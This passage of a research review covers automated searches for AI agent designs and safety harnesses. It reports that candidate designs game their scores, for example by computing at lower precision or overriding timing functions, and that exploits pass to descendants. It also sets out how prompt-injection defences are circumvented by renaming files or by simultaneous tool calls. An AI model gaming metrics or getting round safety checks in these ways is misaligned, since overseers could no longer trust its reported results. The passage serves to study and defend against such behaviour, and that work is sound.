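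The most detailed accounts come from benchmarks rather than searches for safe agents. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports that its checks rejected 589 kernel submissions (14.5%) and breaks them down by exploit. The largest group, 259, did the calculation at lower precision than the task required, and another 134 overrode the functions that measured time. *Incident-Arena* (2026) gives each attempt a suspicion score from 0 to 1 and publishes its cutoffs, 0.3 for questionable behaviour and 0.85 for an exploit. It separately counts exploits that earned the reward.

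*OWE-Bench* (2026) releases a list of every deliberate exploit attempt found in its audited leaderboard runs, with the reward each one received. It lists eleven borderline cases separately, so a reader who disagrees with a decision can reverse it and recalculate. Researchers running a search could likewise publish the code and scores of every excluded design and of those that only just passed.

A paper could also measure gaming in the designs its search selected. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) measured how often its discovered agents exploited the scoring on 38 held-out cases from a type of task not used in selection. The rate fell from earlier to later agents in the lineage. A low rate on such cases supports a headline claim that a count of exclusions cannot, because it also covers gaming that the exclusion rule missed.

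Reporting results both with and without the exclusion lets readers see how much depends on it. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) cites a case in which stricter testing lowered the measured speed of the best model's kernels on a benchmark from 1.43 to 0.88 times that of the reference programs, which means the kernels were slower than the programs they were meant to improve. AgentBreeder's correction is milder, but its two averages, 79.4% and 117.0%, should be reported together for the same reason.

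### What a better final choice cannot recover

Excluding gamed candidates at the end of a search can only improve the choice among designs the search has already produced. *JET* (2026) measured how much this matters in a search for agent programs guided by a judge model. With a judge that followed fixed criteria, the selected programs earned a mean true reward of 0.6965. A perfect choice among the same programs would have raised it to about 0.7046. When the judge evolved, the search produced better programs, and the selected ones earned 0.7797. Perfect final selection under the fixed judge would have closed only about a tenth of the gap between the two results.

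Gamed designs may also have held back the search in AgentBreeder's GPQA run, since they could still serve as parents throughout. Excluding the gamed design corrected the reported result, but the design that remained was only slightly safer than the best seed. Repeating the run with the exclusion applied in every generation would show whether gamed designs held the search back.

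## Screening candidates while the search is running

Gamed designs that serve as parents can use up much of a search's budget before anyone excludes them. Suppose a search produces ten candidates in each of 20 generations, and the lineage of one gamed design supplies half of all parents from the fifth generation on. About 75 of the 200 candidates will then belong to that lineage, and evaluating each one takes as much computation as evaluating a design that isn't gamed. An exclusion rule applied at the end would remove them, leaving only about 125 candidates to choose from.

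### How exploits pass to descendants

In their survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue that inheritance makes reward hacking worse. If a single deployed agent finds a flaw in its score, the exploit lasts only as long as the agent, but an exploit in a design's code or workflow passes to every design built from that one. Lin, Deng and colleagues expect the population to converge on an almost perfect exploit, because the candidates that exploit the flaw best also leave the most descendants.

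Selection can also remove real protections. A safety filter slows an agent down and blocks some answers that would have scored well, so a variant without the filter has an advantage wherever the score doesn't measure what the filter prevents. Even if each child is at most 10% less protected than its parent, ten generations can reduce protection to 35% of its original level without any single comparison of parent and child looking alarming. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend auditing lineages, for example by comparing a design with its ancestor ten generations back.

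They describe this part of their survey as theoretical, and they support it with an argument rather than a measurement. They did run an experiment on Hermes, an open-source framework for agents that update themselves, in which all 40 of the attacks they planted persisted. Because they planted the harmful changes themselves, the experiment is no evidence that selection would favour such changes. The missing measurement would be easy to make in a search that already stores each candidate's parents. Researchers could count the descendants of every excluded design and add up the compute used to evaluate them.

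Cleaning up after a bad update is harder than it sounds. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 683 papers and found plenty of work on blocking bad updates but little on repairing the descendants of one that got through. In their model of the loop, each proposed change has an estimated utility but must also meet certain safety conditions to be kept, however useful it is. Screening in every generation applies those conditions before a candidate can become a parent.

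### A reviewer that never sees the tasks

*EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of screen in a search for harnesses that resist both direct attacks, in which the user asks for something harmful, and indirect attacks, in which the harmful instruction is in a file or message that the agent reads. Each harness combines written safety policies with code that can inspect, rewrite or block the agent's tool calls. The search runs separately for each combination of model and domain, such as finance.

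At the start of each round, a proposer called the Designer reads the scores and failures of earlier harnesses and a description of the domain, which covers the tools, the sources the agent may trust and the security requirements. It then writes a new harness. Initially, the archive holds only an undefended agent and some principles from CaMeL and DRIFT, two hand-designed defences.

Before any test, a separate model call, the Criticizer, reviews the harness. It also gets the domain description, but not the search tasks, the earlier results or the Designer's reasoning. For each rule, it looks for the easiest way around that keeps the attacker's intent, such as renaming a file, moving it, rephrasing an instruction or using an equivalent tool. A rule that blocks uploads only of a file called "passwords.txt" would fail, because an attacker could rename the file. The Designer has to repair any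 such rule and resubmit the harness. Yu and colleagues' overfitting judge also works without records of failed tasks, but it reads only the latest edit.

A harness that passes review goes through four tests, described here for DecodingTrust-Agent, a benchmark for agents with tools. A static check confirms that the harness loads and leaves protected components alone. A trial on three tasks catches crashes and severe over-refusal. After twelve tasks, the program compares the harness with the undefended agent and stops testing the harness only if, with 95% confidence, it scores more than ten points worse. The remaining harnesses run on the full search sample of 30 tasks. Each stage reuses the results of the one before.

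The program ranks harnesses by

score = U − A,

where U is the percentage of ordinary tasks that the agent completes and A is the attack success rate over both kinds of attack. The model that serves as the Designer then sorts the failures by cause for the next round. When the budget runs out, the program returns the harness with the highest score.

An agent that refuses everything scores 0. As with an average of safety and helpfulness, refusing at random lowers the score of any agent whose completion rate on ordinary tasks is higher than the rate at which attacks succeed against it, but the penalty can be small. On held-out file-system tasks, an undefended agent running on Kimi-K2.5 completes 80.0% of ordinary tasks and 72.9% of attacks succeed against it, so it scores only 7.1. If the search tasks are similar, a harness that refused everything would probably pass the twelve-task comparison.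 Eliminating it would depend on the three-task trial or on a better candidate outranking it.

### Results on held-out tasks

The largest experiment covers five models in three domains (file systems, finance and telecoms), with one search for each of the fifteen pairs. These are the average held-out results, in percent:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful direct attacks | Successful indirect attacks |
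|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 | 50.9 | 40.4 |
| DRIFT | 77.1 | 49.3 | 35.2 |
| CaMeL | 69.7 | 44.3 | 31.1 |
| Progent | 56.4 | 14.7 | 6.3 |
| EvoSafeHarness | 79.8 | 12.6 | 7.4 |

Progent, a hand-designed defence that restricts the agent's tool use, stops about as many attacks as EvoSafeHarness but lowers performance on ordinary tasks by 26.7 points, compared with 3.3 for EvoSafeHarness. EvoSafeHarness had one advantage in this comparison, because it had a separate search for each model and domain, while Li and colleagues used each rival defence unchanged throughout.

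Although attack success fell on average, it did not fall at all in three of the 53 risk categories. Scams aimed at a financial client, for example, succeeded 60% of the time with or without the harness. In these cases the agent does something it is allowed to do, such as emailing a named person, and the harm comes from what the email says.

On AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, the evolved harnesses completed 82.8% of user tasks with no successful attacks, while CaMeL completed 41.0% with none. Li and colleagues then ran the same harnesses on AgentDyn, which has unfamiliar tools and longer tasks. The harnesses completed 75.0% of those tasks, again with no successful attacks. Undefended agents completed 73.3%, and 12.8% of attacks against them succeeded. A harness that relied on names or phrases from AgentDojo should have done badly on AgentDyn, so this result is the best evidence that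 the search found general protections.

An attacking model was also allowed to revise each attack up to 16 times after seeing how the agent responded. On Agent-SafetyBench, a benchmark of broader agent risks, attack success rose from 10.7% to 17.9%. Those percentages are consistent with an increase from three successes to five on 28 tasks, so they are weak evidence of robustness.

### How much the reviewer contributes

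To measure the reviewer's effect, Li and colleagues ran searches for Kimi-K2.5 with and without it. The scores are U − A:

| Domain | Search score, reviewed | Search score, unreviewed | Held-out score, reviewed | Held-out score, unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 65 | 65 | 69.0 | 50.5 |
| Telecoms | 85 | 95 | 85.2 | 76.2 |
| File systems | 35 | 45 | 81.4 | 50.5 |

The unreviewed harnesses did at least as well on the search tasks but averaged 19.5 points worse on the held-out ones. An audit of the code found five rules in the unreviewed harnesses that depended on literal names, compared with two in the reviewed ones. In telecoms, one of these rules protected personal data only when the agent called one of two named tools. That rule produced the harness's lead on the search tasks, and any other tool with the same function would bypass it. But neither finance harness contained a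 rule of this kind, so something else must explain the 18.6-point gap there.

Each result comes from a single search, and searches seem to vary a lot. One search in the main experiment used the same model, file-system domain and proposer, but an earlier version of the reviewer. The resulting harness scored 51.4 on the held-out tasks, barely above the 50.5 without a reviewer. Over all three domains, the main experiment's harnesses averaged 67.3, which is 8.3 points better than the unreviewed ones. The reviewer probably helps, but its effect may be smaller than 19.5 points.

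In the file-system search without a reviewer, the Designer detected that its leading harness recognised dangerous files by name. It wrote two more candidates that checked what a command does, and these blocked renamed versions of the attack. The search still chose the original because the scores tied and ties went to the harness that used fewer tokens. Li and colleagues conclude that review has to come before scoring, but a test with renamed files just before the final choice would also have worked, since the better candidates were already in the archive. Early review matters most when every candidate left in the search depends on the same brittle rule.

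The staged tests mainly reduce token use. In a replay of 22 sets of candidates, they used 43.6% fewer tokens than the original schedule and picked the same winner every time. The original schedule did not reuse results between stages, so a candidate that reached the end ran 45 tasks instead of 30. Reusing results could therefore explain most of the saving.

For the last comparison, Li and colleagues adapted Meta-Harness, the general-purpose search by Lee and colleagues, to Agent-SafetyBench. The harness it produced scored 47.3 on held-out tasks, compared with 61.9 for EvoSafeHarness. The two searches differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of screening.

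### Choosing among the candidates that remain

After screening, the search still needs an acceptance rule that weighs safety against usefulness. Yu and colleagues compared several on their 30 search tasks from SecRepoBench:

| Acceptance rule | Working code | Secure code | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (seed harness) | 66.7% | 56.7% | 46.7% |
| Functionality only | 73.3% | 60.0% | 56.7% |
| Security only | 70.0% | 66.7% | 46.7% |
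| Hard constraint on security | 70.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Weighted sum | 70.0% | 73.3% | 70.0% |
| Alternating objectives | 70.0% | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| Tchebycheff rule | 76.7% | 93.3% | 76.7% |

The Tchebycheff rule, which Harmony Harness uses, judges a harness H by its largest weighted shortfall:

g(H) = maxⱼ λⱼ · |zⱼ − fⱼ(H)|.

Here fⱼ(H) is the harness's score on objective j, zⱼ is the best score any harness has reached on that objective, and the weights λⱼ add up to 1. A lower g is better.

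Suppose the best scores so far are 80% for functionality and 90% for security. Harness P scores 80% and 60%, and harness Q scores 70% and 68%. If the scores are added, P ranks higher, with 140 against 138. The Tchebycheff rule instead compares each harness's largest weighted shortfall from the best scores. With equal weights, this is 0.5 × 30 = 15 for P and 0.5 × 22 = 11 for Q, so Q ranks higher despite P's lead in functionality.

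Harmony Harness applies several sets of weights at once and keeps one harness for each set. For example, with a weight of 0.9 on functionality, P would win by 3 to 9. A new harness can replace at most two of the kept harnesses, which limits how quickly a gamed design can displace the others.

A gamed candidate can still distort the search without becoming a parent, because its scores count towards the best values. If the best security score so far were 69%, the rule with equal weights would favour P, with a score of 4.5 to Q's 5. A single gamed candidate with a security score of 100% would make the rule favour Q, with 16 to P's 20. An exclusion rule therefore needs to remove a gamed candidate's scores from the best values as well as its code from the parent pool.

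The 93.3% in the table is less impressive than it looks. The Tchebycheff search produced secure code for six more tasks than the weighted sum, but code that was both secure and working for only two more. In five tasks, its code withstood the exploit but failed the functional tests.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the rule itself. Yu and colleagues say they held the rest of the system fixed for this comparison. But in another experiment, the Tchebycheff rule without their separate editing of parts and per-task planning reached 63.3% joint success, below the weighted sum's 70.0%. Adding separate editing raised it to 66.7%, and adding planning raised it to 76.7%. They attribute the overall margin to the combination.

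In theory, the rule can also find designs on parts of the Pareto front that curve inwards, which a weighted sum can't find whatever the weights. On these benchmarks, however, functionality and security often improved together. Yu and colleagues mainly credit the rule with keeping steady pressure on whichever objective lags behind.

### Should safety be a constraint?

Some researchers think a design should have to meet a safety requirement before its other scores count, because under a weighted sum, enough extra usefulness can always make up for a loss of safety. For example, a hospital might decide that an agent may leak patient records in at most one of 10,000 attempted attacks, and better appointment scheduling would be no reason to relax that limit. Setting a fixed requirement also makes people state it openly, whereas a weight leaves it implicit in the tradeoff between safety and usefulness.

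Yu and colleagues object that a search stops improving security once it meets the threshold. In their test, the constrained search ended with 60.0% security, only 3.3 points above the seed. However, that figure depends on the threshold, because with a higher one the search would have found either a more secure harness or none.

The objection also applies only if the constraint is on safety. Wang and colleagues constrain usefulness instead and keep minimising attack success, so their search never stops rewarding safety. This seems better when a search might select agents that refuse every request, because it rules out useless agents directly. Whoever deploys the selected agent can still set a maximum attack success rate.

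### How many trials a decision needs

Any acceptance rule makes mistakes with too few trials. Suppose a parent behaves safely 90% of the time, and an edit lowers this to 50%. The search runs both versions the same number of times and keeps the edit if the child does at least as well as the parent. With three trials each, the damaging edit passes 24% of the time, and with ten it passes 3% of the time. If the proposer makes ten such edits, the chance that at least one passes is 93% with three trials and 26% with ten. An edit that lowers safety only to 70% passes 47% of the time with three trials and 19% with ten.

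On a fixed budget, running more trials per candidate means testing fewer candidates. A sensible compromise is to reject obviously bad designs after a few trials and accept good ones only after many, which is roughly how the stages in EvoSafeHarness work.

Scores on even 30 tasks can be misleading. In one of the telecoms searches, an early harness scored 95 and a later one scored 90. The early harness capped the number of changes the agent could make, but simultaneous calls could all pass the check before the counter updated. The later harness fixed this, and attack success on a wider set of search tasks fell from 5% to 0%.

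### Attacks that evolve with the designs

Extra trials reduce the effect of luck on scores but don't prevent gaming, because a candidate that games the metric will score high again when retested. Wang and colleagues also change the attacks. They warn that optimising repeatedly against one family of attacks may produce defences that work only on the benchmark.

The search first evolves harnesses against AgentDyn's fixed attacks. A harness can become a parent only if it keeps at least 80% of the initial harness's useful work. Because the comparison is always with the initial harness, small losses can't build up past that limit over generations. If each child only had to keep 80% of its own parent's successes, useful work could fall to 33% of the original level in five generations.

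Harnesses that miss the minimum stay in the archive as examples of what went wrong. Later designs can't inherit their code, but the proposer can read about them and might still copy an idea.

Next, the harnesses stay fixed while a language model rewrites the attacks. The model starts from cases where a good harness completed the user's task and resisted the attack, and it changes only the text an attacker would control. The program keeps a new attack only if it succeeds and the agent still completes the user's task, which excludes attacks that merely break the agent. This produced 82 distinct attacks, 43 of which also succeeded against all four harnesses chosen to test transfer.

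The harnesses then evolve further, with resistance to the new attacks as an additional objective. To test whether this helps, Wang and colleagues continued the search from the same point with and without the new attacks, for 128 more attempts each. Similar numbers of harnesses met the usefulness minimum in the two searches (37 and 38). Of these, four from the search with the new attacks let through at most 32 of the benchmark's 560 attacks, compared with one from the other search. The result favours adaptive attacks, but it rests on very few harnesses.

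Attacks from the adaptive search and an equal number generated by fixed rules each led to a harness with 3.0% attack success on the benchmark, but the harness from the adaptive search retained more useful work.

The same 560 episodes guided the search, so the 3.0% is not a held-out result. Wang and colleagues also ran the winning harness on another model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, without evolving it further. In that test, 0.9% of the benchmark's attacks succeeded, compared with 15 of the 82 evolved attacks (18%), even though the search had already used those evolved attacks to improve its harnesses. An attacker who kept adapting might succeed more often.

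An attack success rate means little unless readers know which attacks it covers. If the attacks or the judge change during a search, researchers can number each version of the evaluator and store that number with every score. They can also run a small, fixed set of safety tests on every generation without using the results for selection. If scores on the fixed tests fall while the selection score rises, that would be a warning of gaming or of the gradual erosion that Lin and colleagues describe.

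### When the screen becomes a target

A screen used in every generation becomes weaker evidence as the search goes on, as does any test that guides selection. The reviewer in EvoSafeHarness is particularly vulnerable to this, because the Designer reads its objections and revises the harness until the harness passes. Some revisions will fix the fault, but others may only make it harder to detect.

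Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the audit that counted name-based rules, and the same model had reviewed harnesses during those searches. The Designer had already revised the reviewed harnesses in response to the model's objections, so a lower count from that model is weak evidence that the review helped. The held-out scores are better evidence because they played no part in the search.

False alarms also accumulate with repeated screening. If a screen wrongly rejects 5% of honest candidates, an honest line of descent has only a 36% chance of passing 20 times in a row. Sending a rejected candidate back for repair loses less than discarding it.

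The best way to address targeting is to keep at least one test out of all selection. Li and colleagues store their held-out tasks where the search code can't reach them and use them only for the final evaluation. This protects against overfitting to the search tasks, but the benchmark's judges score both sets, so a judge's error could raise both scores. A reserved test gives stronger evidence if it also uses a different judge and includes both harmless requests that resemble the attacks and attacks from people who had no part in the search.

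A held-out test stays independent only if researchers don't use it to choose between searches. Suppose a team runs five searches that produce equally good harnesses, each with a true U of 80% and a true A of 10%, and publishes the one with the best held-out score. With 30 ordinary tasks and 70 attacks, the standard error of that score is about eight points, so the published score will be about nine points too high on average.
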